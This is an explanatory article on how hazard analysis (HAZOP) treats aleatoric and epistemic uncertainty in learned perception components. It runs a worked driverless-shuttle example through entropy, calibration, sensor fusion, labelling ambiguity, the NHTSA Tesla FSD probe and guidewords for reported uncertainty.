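# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the hazard analysis of learned components

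## What hazard analysis asks of a learned component, and the two kinds of uncertainty

Hazard analysis is an early stage of safety engineering in which a team works out how a system could hurt someone. The team then rates the risks, devises safeguards, writes requirements and tests the result. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from written rules. A common example is a vehicle's camera-based pedestrian detector.

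A learned component can be uncertain for two reasons. Its input may contain too little information to determine the answer, as when a distant figure in the rain covers only a handful of pixels. This is aleatoric uncertainty. The component may also not have learned enough to answer, even from a clear image, which is epistemic uncertainty. Hazard analysts care about the distinction because the two causes seem to call for different fixes. Researchers still dispute how sound the distinction is and whether anyone can measure the two kinds separately.

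### How a HAZOP study works

One of the oldest and most widely used methods of hazard analysis is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which Lawley introduced for the chemical industry in 1974. The method has a small vocabulary. A hazard is a source of potential harm, and a mishap is the harm itself. A deviation is a departure from what the designers intended, a cause is a reason why the deviation could occur, and a mitigation makes the deviation rarer or its consequences milder. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, set out the procedure in four steps:

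1. The organisers fix the scope and aims of the study and bring together specialists who know the system's design, operation and maintenance.
2. The team draws a model of the system. Each node in the model stands for one function, and the links between nodes stand for flows of data or control.
3. At each node the team combines guidewords with attributes. A guideword is a short prompt such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" or "early", and an attribute is whatever the function acts on or delivers. In a chemical plant, "less" applied to a volume of water gives the deviation "too little water added".
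4. Where a deviation could be dangerous, the team records the hazard, its possible causes and the mitigations for each. New safety requirements often follow.

The guidewords matter because they force the team through the dull combinations as well as the ones that come to mind unprompted.

Qi and colleagues tried the method on an underwater robot that finds its dock by camera. At the link that carries images from the camera to the classifier, they combined "no" with the attribute "action", meaning that the robot does nothing and the current pushes it about. The hazard is an erratic trajectory, and one cause is a brief loss of sensor data. They list three mitigations for that cause: carrying acoustic guidance as a second sense, following a route planned in advance, or keeping the maximum safe distance "if uncertain". The last works only if something on board measures uncertainty well.

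### Where learned components strain the method

HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something departs from the design intent. A valve's design intent is on its drawing, but a learned component has a set of training examples in place of a written specification. As the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out, this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. Some learning algorithms have trouble satisfying this assumption.

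A HAZOP team can still write "no detection" on its worksheet, but no document lists all the images in which the component should have detected something. Qi and colleagues met a related difficulty. Their system-level analysis identified "misclassification" as a cause, but some of the mitigations for it depend on how engineers trained and built the classifier, which a system diagram does not show. They therefore ran further studies of the development process and the inside of the model, using guidewords adapted to machine learning.

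A learned component also strains hazard analysis because it can be wrong when nothing is broken. ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, deals with faults and assumes that the intended function is safe. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from gaps in the specification or from inadequate performance, and it names machine learning as a technology to which these concerns particularly apply. (A second edition was at working-draft stage in July 2026.) EU law makes a similar division. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, puts hazards without system faults in a separate category, "operational safety", and gives missed detections as an example.

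Under ISO 21448, engineers also sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the aim as reducing the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. "Unknown" here refers to the engineers' knowledge, not to the model's epistemic uncertainty, which can be high even for a scenario the engineers know well.

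This analysis is done for a specific operational design domain (ODD), which the European Commission defines as the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed, including weather, geography, time of day and traffic. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* suggests that the domain of a low-speed shuttle might be urban areas with predefined routes that pedestrians and cyclists share. A vehicle has to detect when it leaves its domain, and if it uses a learned component to do so, that component will also make errors.

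### An illustrative shuttle

The running example is a fictional driverless passenger shuttle that travels a fixed urban route at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h). A camera feeds a learned pedestrian detector. For each object, the detector outputs probabilities for a few classes and an estimate of distance, and a planner uses both to decide whether to brake. The shuttle takes 0.5 s to react and then slows at 3 m/s². All figures are illustrative.

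The stopping distance is the distance covered during the reaction time plus the braking distance:

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 8 × 0.5 + 8²/(2 × 3) = 4 + 10.7 ≈ 14.7 m

If the detector first reports a stationary pedestrian at 20 m, the shuttle stops with about 5 m to spare. If it first reports the pedestrian at 12 m, the shuttle is still moving at 4 m/s when it reaches the person. A half-second delay in the detector's report adds another 4 m to the distance the shuttle needs to stop. The same wrong output can therefore be harmless at 40 m and dangerous at 15 m, so an error rate that ignores distance is of limited use to a hazard analyst.

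### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

The true relation between an input x and its answer y is the conditional probability p(y | x). Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of y under p(y | x), which remains even if p(y | x) is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing what p(y | x) is. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the final prediction, which includes both kinds.

Two coins show the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Someone tossed the first coin ten thousand times and got heads half the time. The second coin is visibly bent, but nobody has tossed it or knows which side the bend favours. A sensible bettor gives heads a probability of one half for both coins, so the total uncertainty about the next toss is the same, and the probability alone does not show how much of it is epistemic. For the first coin, practically all of it is aleatoric, and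 the bettor would learn next to nothing from further tosses. For the second coin, part of it is epistemic. A thousand tosses might show that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty about the next toss would then be almost entirely aleatoric.

At dusk, in rain, the shuttle's camera picks up a dark upright shape 35 m ahead, a few pixels wide. Some scenes that produce this image contain a pedestrian and others contain a bollard. Even a detector that had learned the exact proportions could not determine which one is present, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. The next day at noon, somebody in a full carnival costume crosses 20 m ahead, in sharp focus. Any passer-by would recognise a person, but the training images included nobody dressed like that, so the detector's uncertainty (if it reports any) is epistemic. Many real cases involve both kinds, such as the same costume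 in the rain. What counts as aleatoric also depends on the model and inputs that the engineers have chosen. With a thermal camera added, for example, the bollard no longer looks like a person.

### Probability, entropy, variance and calibration

A classifier assigns each class a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. For one object, the shuttle's detector might output 0.7 for "pedestrian", 0.2 for "cyclist" and 0.1 for "background". The largest probability, 0.7, is called the softmax confidence, after softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities.

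Entropy condenses the whole list into one number:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of class k, and entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally likely. The example above has an entropy of 1.16 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 for three classes. With two classes, a 50/50 split gives 1 bit, 90/10 gives 0.47 and 99/1 gives 0.08. Entropy does not depend on which class has which probability. Outputs of 99% "pedestrian" and 99% "background" have the same entropy when the remaining 1% is on a single class, although a mistake in the first makes the shuttle stop needlessly and a mistake in the second makes it keep driving.

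Uncertainty in a numerical output such as distance is usually measured by variance, the average squared gap between the quantity and its mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Suppose the detector estimates that a pedestrian is 18 m away, with a standard deviation of 2 m (a variance of 4 m²). If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 5% chance that the pedestrian is inside the 14.7 m stopping distance.

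These numbers are of little use unless they are calibrated, meaning that they match what happens on the road. The National Academies define an output as well calibrated if things reported with probability p turn out to be true with frequency p in actual use. For example, if a component predicts a set of places where a pedestrian may be heading and gives that set a probability of 0.99, the true destination must be in the set 99% of the time.

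A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 2% of camera frames contain a pedestrian, a detector that outputs 0.02 for every frame is perfectly calibrated, but its output gives no indication of which frames contain one. Calibration is also an average, so a detector can be well calibrated over a year of driving and poorly calibrated at dusk. This is a reason to measure calibration separately for each scenario, as the National Academies recommend. Calibrating a component takes comparatively little data, but that data must resemble the data it will receive after deployment, which engineers have to assume in advance.

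### From risk analysis to machine learning

Risk analysts were separating the two kinds of uncertainty well before vehicles used neural networks. Specialists in earthquake risk made the separation a formal requirement. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, reviewing the methodology of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, called this separation a fundamental aspect of the methodology and judged that much, perhaps most, of the effort in a study that followed it would go into handling uncertainty. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, described six levels of sophistication in the treatment of uncertainty, discussed them in the context of the history of American risk management, and asked what one field of application could learn from another.

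*On the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (Aguirre, Sallak and colleagues, 2013) describes this distinction as the most common classification of uncertainty in reliability and risk analysis. The paper attributes aleatory uncertainty (the older spelling of "aleatoric") to natural variability and treats it as irreducible. It attributes epistemic uncertainty to a lack of knowledge, which analysts can reduce by gathering information.

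Machine learning adopted the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", along with their link to safety. Manning's *Safety*, a textbook chapter for data scientists, defines safety in terms of harm and the two uncertainties, with the aim of minimising both. The meaning of the terms has loosened, though. The National Academies' list of causes of aleatoric uncertainty includes measurement noise, mislabelled training images, and relevant facts that no sensor records. Engineers can do something about all three, so "irreducible" in this setting means roughly that more data of the same kind will not help.

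On that reading, the distinction should help engineers choose a remedy, because noise in the data and gaps in what the model has learned call for different ones. If the uncertainty is epistemic, engineers should collect more data and retrain. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, gives a rough check. If the curve is still climbing, more data will improve performance. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, engineers should look for better sensors or better labelling, and accept that some of it will remain, because a camera cannot record what is around a corner. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) similarly gives more reliable or independent technology as the main remedy for aleatory uncertainty in detection equipment. It also warns that better information can increase uncertainty of either kind by exposing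 sources that nobody had recognised.

The response on the road can also differ. When the vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, the National Academies suggest slowing down and moving closer, or turning up the headlights at night, since either may improve the image. If the object is new to the system and looks capable of moving, they recommend a very large safety margin.

For the shuttle, engineers could address the ambiguous shape with a thermal camera or a lower speed at dusk, and the carnival costume with new training images. Swapping these remedies would waste money. Ten thousand more dusk images from the same camera would leave the shape just as ambiguous, and a thermal camera would be an indirect way to address the detector's unfamiliarity with costumes. To choose correctly, the engineers need to know which kind of uncertainty they have, but the detector may output "0.6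 pedestrian" in both cases.

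## Deciding what counts as irreducible: sensors, labels and operating conditions

Whether the shuttle's "0.6 pedestrian" reflects aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty depends on the inputs the detector receives, the definition of each label, the class of models engineers train, and the conditions in which the shuttle may drive. Engineers settle all four before they measure anything, and changing any of them can make seemingly irreducible uncertainty reducible.

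### A label that depends on the modeller

Structural engineers faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Two competent teams can therefore label the same uncertainty differently without disagreeing about any physical fact, because only one of them has a way to reduce it.

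Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that the roll of a die is deterministic given enough microscopic information, so the uncertainty is aleatoric only for models that do not track the die's motion. They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where standard theory rules out any finer description that would restore determinism. A pedestrian in fog is like the die, because the person is either there or not and the uncertainty comes from what the camera recorded.

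If the label is partly a choice, it is fair to ask whether it matters. PNNL, a US national laboratory, reports a view from nuclear risk analysis that an ambiguous label is unimportant as long as it does not affect what a study tells decision-makers. Sometimes it does affect that. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's own reason for caring is that a shared gap in knowledge makes errors occur together. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If the cause is independent noise in each frame, the detector misses the same person three times running with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. If instead one pedestrian in ten wears clothing that the detector never learned, and it misses that person in every frame, the probability is 10%. An analyst who mistakes the second case for the first underestimates the hazard a hundredfold. (Fog also lasts from one frame to the next, so aleatoric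 uncertainty can produce runs of errors too.)

The model class also affects whether uncertainty counts as irreducible. If the shuttle's engineers shrink each image to a quarter of its width and height to save computing time, a figure 12 pixels wide becomes 3 pixels wide. More training images will not recover the lost detail, so within that design the resulting uncertainty behaves like noise. A network that accepts full-size images might remove it. Haußmann and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty relative to the chosen model class, but they count the error from too narrow a class as epistemic, because a richer model would reduce it. An analyst therefore has to state whether the model class is open to change.

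### A thermal sensor in the fog

In fog, the shuttle's camera produces a set of images that look identical, of which 30% show a pedestrian and 70% show a post. With no other information, the detector makes the fewest errors by always answering "post", which is wrong 30% of the time. The entropy is 0.88 bits. For a detector that has learned the 30% exactly, all of this uncertainty is aleatoric, as with the dark shape at dusk.

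Minimizing the error rate is a poor goal here, because all the remaining errors are missed pedestrians. A planner that brakes for every such image would brake unnecessarily 70% of the time but would not miss any pedestrians.

Now the engineers add a thermal sensor that reads "warm" for 95% of pedestrians and 5% of posts, and these figures hold in fog. Out of 1,000 encounters, the counts are:

| | Warm | Cold | Total |
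|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Post | 35 | 665 | 700 |

The detector can now answer "pedestrian" when the reading is warm and "post" when it is cold. It makes 50 errors in 1,000, or 5%, and only 15 of them are missed pedestrians. Among warm readings, 89% are pedestrians and the entropy is 0.50 bits. Among cold readings, 2.2% are pedestrians and the entropy is 0.15 bits. The average, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is

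0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26 bits.

This is an instance of a general rule. Let Y be the answer, X₁ the camera image and X₂ the thermal reading, and let H(Y | X₁) be the entropy that remains, on average, once the detector has the image. Then

H(Y | X₁, X₂) ≤ H(Y | X₁).

An extra input never increases the average uncertainty of someone who knows the true probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021) illustrate this with two classes that overlap when a model has one feature but can become separable when it has a second.

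The rule holds only on average, and a single reading can increase uncertainty. In a different set of images, only 2% show a pedestrian, which gives an entropy of 0.14 bits. A warm reading raises the probability of a pedestrian to 28% and the entropy to 0.85 bits. The sensor is still working correctly, because the earlier near-certainty was wrong for this object. A test that requires every reading to reduce uncertainty would reject a good sensor.

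The thermal sensor can remove 0.62 bits of the original uncertainty, reducing it from 0.88 to 0.26 bits. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same subtraction for language models, with extra context in place of the extra sensor. It defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever an experiment can reduce, so the split between epistemic and aleatoric depends on "the experiment apparatus available". By this definition, the 0.62 bits are epistemic for a team that can buy the sensor and effectively aleatoric for a team that cannot. Keeping the input x fixed, as p(y | x) does, keeps the classification from varying between teams, but the analyst must then always say what x is.

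The extra input can come from outside the vehicle. In *UECP*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate uncertainty from the density of lidar returns (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Few returns come from places that are hidden or that reflect the beam away. The researchers treat high uncertainty there as a sign that the vehicle needs data from nearby vehicles. The shuttle's own sensors cannot detect a pedestrian behind a parked van, but another vehicle's sensors may.

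The 30% is an estimate. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact. In their example, the wind load on a building is random, but engineers describe its randomness from historical records, so the description has epistemic uncertainty that more records would reduce. If the shuttle's engineers got their 30% from 60 pedestrians in 200 images, the true share could plausibly be from 24% to 36%, and more images would narrow that range.

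### What a second sensor costs

The inequality applies to a detector that uses the true probabilities for every combination of inputs. A real detector's probabilities have to be estimated from data, and a second sensor multiplies the combinations. Suppose camera images fall into 10 types and the engineers have 10,000 labelled examples, 1,000 of each type. An estimated share of 30% then has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. If thermal readings also fall into 10 types, there are 100 combinations with 100 examples each. The standard error rises to 4.6 points, so the second sensor increases epistemic uncertainty while reducing aleatoric uncertainty.

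Neural networks reduce this effect because they generalize from each input to similar ones. Rare combinations, such as a sun-warmed post or a pedestrian in a wet, well-insulated coat, remain a problem. The new sensor can also fail or get dirty, which gives the HAZOP team another node to examine.

Recent work on sensor fusion, the combining of data from several sensors, shows how much can go wrong when one of them degrades. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, tested driving systems on 36 simulated routes while corrupting the camera, the lidar or both. The faults included blackouts, blur, low light and mud on the lens. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, so a perfect score is 100. These are the means and standard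 deviations over three runs:

| System | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor alone | 18.4 ± 6.1 | 16.8 ± 6.5 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| Both sensors, learned attention | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
| Both sensors, weighted by estimated reliability | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

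With the camera corrupted, adding a working lidar at equal weight brought no benefit. The difference between the scores, 14.7 and 18.4, is smaller than the spread between runs, so it is not good evidence of harm either. The best system estimates how badly each part of each sensor's data is damaged and discounts the damaged parts. Its lead may be smaller on a real road, because most of the test faults came from the same catalogue as its training faults, although the routes and random seeds were new. It also barely responds to a mild colour shift, which raised its uncertainty estimate by a factor of only 1.1, compared with 37.5 for total loss of the camera signal. The scores measure driving performance, so they do not show how much of the drop in performance was epistemic.

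*CRUISE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an ordinary camera paired with a thermal camera, the combination proposed for the shuttle. The models had to label every pixel of a scene, and were scored on the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. On a set of day and night street images, two models that used only the ordinary camera scored 40.2% and 43.2%. Six models that used both cameras, without any uncertainty estimate, scored between 44.8% and 58.5%. The models also differ in design, so the thermal camera may account for only part of the gap.

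Their own method also weights sensors by estimated reliability. On a second dataset, with a camera and several other sensors, it scored 34.0% when the camera images were under-exposed and between 46.7% and 52.7% under four other faults. On a third dataset, for 3D object detection, under-exposure reduced performance no more than the other faults did. A team therefore cannot assume that a second sensor will compensate for the first in its own conditions just because it did in another team's.

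The method first estimates uncertainty as the distance between the current data and stored training examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a large distance can result from either a degraded sensor or a valid scene that is new to the model, so the distance alone does not make the distinction the analyst wants. They pass the estimate to a vision-language model for refinement. The whole system takes 0.64 to 0.70 seconds per frame on one graphics card, and the shuttle would travel more than 5 m in that time.

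### When annotators disagree

Labels add a third source of uncertainty, because the question put to annotators can be ambiguous. Suppose ten annotators look at a sharp, well-lit image of someone pushing a bicycle. Six choose "pedestrian" and four choose "cyclist", which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. They all see the same thing, so a better camera would not reduce their disagreement. Training on ten thousand similar images with the same split would only make the detector output 60/40 more precisely.

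One sentence in the labelling guide, such as "a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian", would remove most of the disagreement. If the planner's decision depends only on whether there is a person in its path, the annotators could be asked that instead. All ten would answer "yes", and the entropy would be zero.

Annotators disagree over a foggy image because they cannot tell what the object is. Rewording the question does not help them, but a later frame from closer up might. To distinguish this from disagreement caused by an unclear question, an analyst can give annotators the same images with a clearer question and check whether they disagree less. Even when annotators agree, the label may be wrong, since ten people may all mistake a distant pedestrian for a post.

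Researchers disagree on whether ambiguity in a question counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Earlier work discussed by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured how much a language model's uncertainty falls when the user clarifies an ambiguous question, and called that difference aleatoric because it originated in the data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that asking the user for clarification makes no sense if the uncertainty is irreducible. The simplest approach for a hazard analyst is to record ambiguity in the question separately, because the remedy is to rewrite the labelling guide or the requirement.

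### Changing where the vehicle may drive

Operating conditions affect the probabilities. If the shuttle moves to a street with many posts and few people, the same foggy image might show a pedestrian 10% of the time instead of 30%. The entropy then falls from 0.88 to 0.47 bits with the same camera and fog. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty from one route may therefore be wrong for another.

The operator can also exclude fog from the ODD, which removes the ambiguous images from normal operation without anyone having to buy a thermal sensor. The shuttle must then recognise fog in time and stop. That may be easier than telling a person from a post, because fog fills the whole image and builds up over minutes, but it still needs its own analysis.

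On 17 October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's supervision, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the findings of the first stage. In mid-2021 Tesla had begun to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash.

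On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was looking at six more incidents. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must complete this stage before it can pursue a recall. The case was still at this stage in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions due by 12 August.

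That letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), defines reduced visibility relative to the vehicle's equipment, which is consistent with Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view. The definition covers circumstances that "the vehicle cannot clear". Ordinary rain may not count, because the vehicle has wipers, and darkness may not count, because it has headlights. Even light shining into the camera may not count, because the vehicle may be able to adjust the exposure. NHTSA also asks how far a newer way of processing the camera signal, which Tesla calls direct photon counting, reduces or eliminates problems such as glare. If it works, some uncertainty that seemed reducible only with a second sensor was reducible with the existing cameras.

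The published findings do not show which kind of uncertainty contributed to the crashes. Glare may have erased the vehicle ahead from the image, in which case more training on the same images would not have helped. Or the image may have held enough information to detect the vehicle, but the software had not learned to use it. The failure to warn is a separate problem, because software can detect that an image is unusable without identifying what is behind the glare.

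NHTSA also asks Tesla about its public statements, including one that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". A manufacturer that sets no minimum visibility for its system has to deal with every ambiguous image that fog, dust and low sun can produce.

### What to write down first

NHTSA's questions are a good template for an analyst's own notes. The agency asks what part each sensor plays, and at what distance the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks which conditions the system recognises and drives through, which ones make it hand over to the driver, and which ones it cannot recognise. The last question is the hardest to answer using the model alone. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a review whose text the author generated with a language model, argues that a model's error bars do not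 account for anything its specification leaves out.

Before calling an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic, the analyst should complete a record like this one for the foggy images:

| Item | Entry for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Question and labels | Is the object a person or a post? A person pushing a bicycle counts as a person. |
| Inputs | One visible-light camera with a clean lens; single frames |
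| Model class | One image network; full-size frames; no memory of earlier frames |
| Operating conditions | Fixed route at up to 8 m/s, fog included |
| Evidence | 200 images, 60 with a pedestrian; true share probably 24% to 36% |
| Conditions the system may not recognise | Dust and low sun; no tests yet |
| Known ways to reduce the uncertainty | Thermal sensor (from 0.88 to about 0.26 bits, if its figures hold in fog); use of later frames |
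| Label and reason | Aleatoric for this design, because the operator has ruled out new sensors and a change of model this year |

The analyst has to revisit the last row whenever another row changes. Some changes, such as a new labelling guide or a winter timetable with more trips in fog, will not look like design changes to the people who make them.

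## Writing the deviations: wrong outputs and wrong statements of uncertainty

Once the team has recorded the question, inputs and operating conditions, it can return to the HAZOP worksheet and write deviations for the detector. The detector sends the planner an output, such as "pedestrian, 18 m", and a figure for how uncertain that output is. Either can be wrong while the other is right, so each needs its own rows. Published adaptations of HAZOP to machine learning offer many guidewords for the output but very few for the uncertainty.

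### Published guidewords

The closest fit to the shuttle is *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022), from the University of York. Molloy and McDermid considered what each of the eleven standard guidewords would mean for a camera system. They dropped "before" and "after" because they care about what ends up in the vehicle's model of the scene, whatever the order. They added "intermittent" for an object that the system finds, loses and finds again. Their final list is "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "other than", "reverse", "early", "late" and "intermittent".

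They illustrate several of these with real failures. A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck ("as well as"), which was probably harmless, since the phantom truck would disappear as the car moved on. Another Tesla classified the moon as an amber traffic light ("other than"), which could make a car slow down when the drivers behind do not expect it. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the software identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact ("late"), after repeatedly reclassifying her ("intermittent").

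Whether a deviation is a hazard therefore depends on the situation, which has its own column in the York worksheets. A car that detects too few lane markings may drift across lanes on a motorway or into oncoming traffic on a two-way road.

The direction of a deviation is easy to get wrong. A vehicle that overestimates the distance to the car ahead will brake too late, but the York worksheet for emergency braking gives the effect as braking too early. The cruise-control worksheet in the same paper has the correct direction. An analyst who copied the emergency-braking entry would record a collision hazard as a cause of driver frustration.

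In their background material, Molloy and McDermid name three sources of uncertainty: how well the model fits, the quality of the input data, and use outside the intended scope. They also warn that a figure such as "93% certain" often lacks a sound statistical basis, but none of their ten guidewords is defined for such figures.

Qi and colleagues cover more of the development process. Their method, HILLS, divides the underwater robot into three levels and runs a HAZOP study on each. The system level covers hardware, data links and users, the lifecycle level covers steps such as collecting and labelling data, and the innermost level covers the network's layers. At the lifecycle level, "less" and "more" refer to amounts of data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. The lower levels also have five new guidewords: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by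 an attacker) and "incapable" (for data nobody can label).

A deviation at the lower levels cannot hurt anyone directly, so Qi and colleagues call its result a latent hazard. For example, "wrong label" leads to low prediction accuracy, which can lead to a misclassification at the system level. A human mistake causes "wrong label", while incomplete data causes "incapable label". The second is close to aleatoric uncertainty, but the worksheet lists the same two mitigations for both.

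In HILLS, uncertainty appears only as a trigger for keeping the maximum safe distance. The published worksheets also include this mitigation for conflicting or delayed information, but they have no row for a robot that is lost and reports low uncertainty.

The third adaptation does have such a row. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a presentation from the Science Division of the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analyses a small driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory. (The views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect HSE policy.) The example worksheet has five guidewords: "misinterpretation", "bias amplification", "overconfidence", "drift" and "generalisation failure". Chambers applies "overconfidence" to the attribute "model confidence". The vehicle's confidence that it can clear an obstacle is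 too high, so it attempts a risky manoeuvre. This happens because nobody has properly validated its confidence scores or because it does not quantify uncertainty at all.

The excerpt has no row for too little confidence. That case is easier to overlook with "overconfidence" than with "less", which comes paired with "more". Chambers also does not sort the causes by kind of uncertainty, although some could be. Glare on a reflective floor suggests aleatoric uncertainty, and too few novel scenarios in training suggest epistemic uncertainty.

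Gaps like these are hard to avoid because no standard procedure exists for adapting guidewords to a new field. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that the adaptation depends on the expertise of whoever starts the study. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which guides European space projects, has a similar gap in its treatment of a related method, failure modes and effects analysis. Its list of failure modes covers functions that a component omits, performs wrongly or performs at the wrong time, and data with the wrong amount, value, range or type. A bad confidence figure could count as a wrong value, but the list does not mention it.

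"Misclassification" is too coarse for a worksheet, whichever guidewords the team uses. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, note that reading a red traffic light as green is a safety problem, while reading green as red mainly hurts performance. They turn HAZOP results into fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to calculate how likely component failures are to cause an accident. A fault tree needs a separate probability for each type of error. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, similarly recommend naming the class and the tolerance. An analyst would write "false negative for a pedestrian" instead of "false negative", and "heading wrong by less than 10°" instead of "wrong heading".

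### Guidewords for reported uncertainty

The standard guidewords work for reported uncertainty too. This table applies eight of them to both attributes of the shuttle's detector:

| Guideword | Output | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses a pedestrian | Reports an object without a usable confidence figure |
| More | Reports two pedestrians where there is one | Reports 55% confidence for a group of objects that it nearly always gets right |
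| Less | Reports one pedestrian where there are three | Reports 99% confidence for a group of objects that it gets wrong one time in ten |
| Part of | Detects only the nearer of two overlapping people | Reports uncertainty about the class but not about the distance |
| Other than | Reports a pedestrian as a bollard | Attaches one object's uncertainty to the object next to it |
| Reverse | Reports an approaching pedestrian as moving away | Reports more confidence when it is wrong than when it is right |
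| Late | First reports a pedestrian at 12 m | Reports high uncertainty after the planner has decided not to brake |
| Intermittent | Changes the class from frame to frame | Jumps between high and low uncertainty for the same object |

The deviation "No" occurs in practice. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), 89 of 973 detections (9.1%) had no usable confidence figure. The researchers kept these detections and assigned them maximum uncertainty, because discarding them would have removed real obstacles from the robots' picture of their surroundings.

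Missing an object is worse. The shuttle's detector reports uncertainty only for objects it finds, so a missed pedestrian has no entry and no uncertainty figure, and the planner receives the same data as it would for an empty road. A "no" in the output column therefore produces a "no" in the uncertainty column, and improving the uncertainty figures for detected objects does not help with missed ones.

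"Less" requires care because a single error cannot show that the reported uncertainty was too low. Suppose the detector reports 1,000 objects as "not a pedestrian", each with 99% confidence. If it is perfectly calibrated, about ten of them are pedestrians. Each is a confident error, but the reported uncertainty has not deviated from its intent. The team still has to decide whether ten such errors in a thousand is acceptable.

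Adding a second attribute also doubles the work. Ten guidewords, two attributes and three object classes give 60 combinations, before the team considers weather or location. Molloy and McDermid suggest skipping a guideword when it only repeats an earlier finding, as "less" often does after "no".

### Crossing the two attributes

The consequences depend on how the two attributes combine. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, divide outputs into correct and incorrect, and into certain and uncertain according to a confidence threshold. The system works normally when an output is certain and switches to a fallback when it is not. Here is the same table for the shuttle, with illustrative counts for 10,000 objects and a threshold of 80% confidence:

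| | Low reported uncertainty | High reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output** | 9,300: the planner acts on a correct output | 600: the shuttle slows or stops without need |
| **Wrong output** | 20: a confident error, which the planner acts on | 80: the planner can fall back on cautious driving |

Confident errors are the most dangerous group because the planner cannot distinguish them from correct, confident outputs. Henne and colleagues define the remaining error rate as the share of all outputs that are confident errors, here 0.2%, and the remaining accuracy rate as the share that are both correct and certain, here 93%. Both rates are necessary because a detector that always reports high uncertainty has no confident errors but keeps the vehicle permanently in its fallback.

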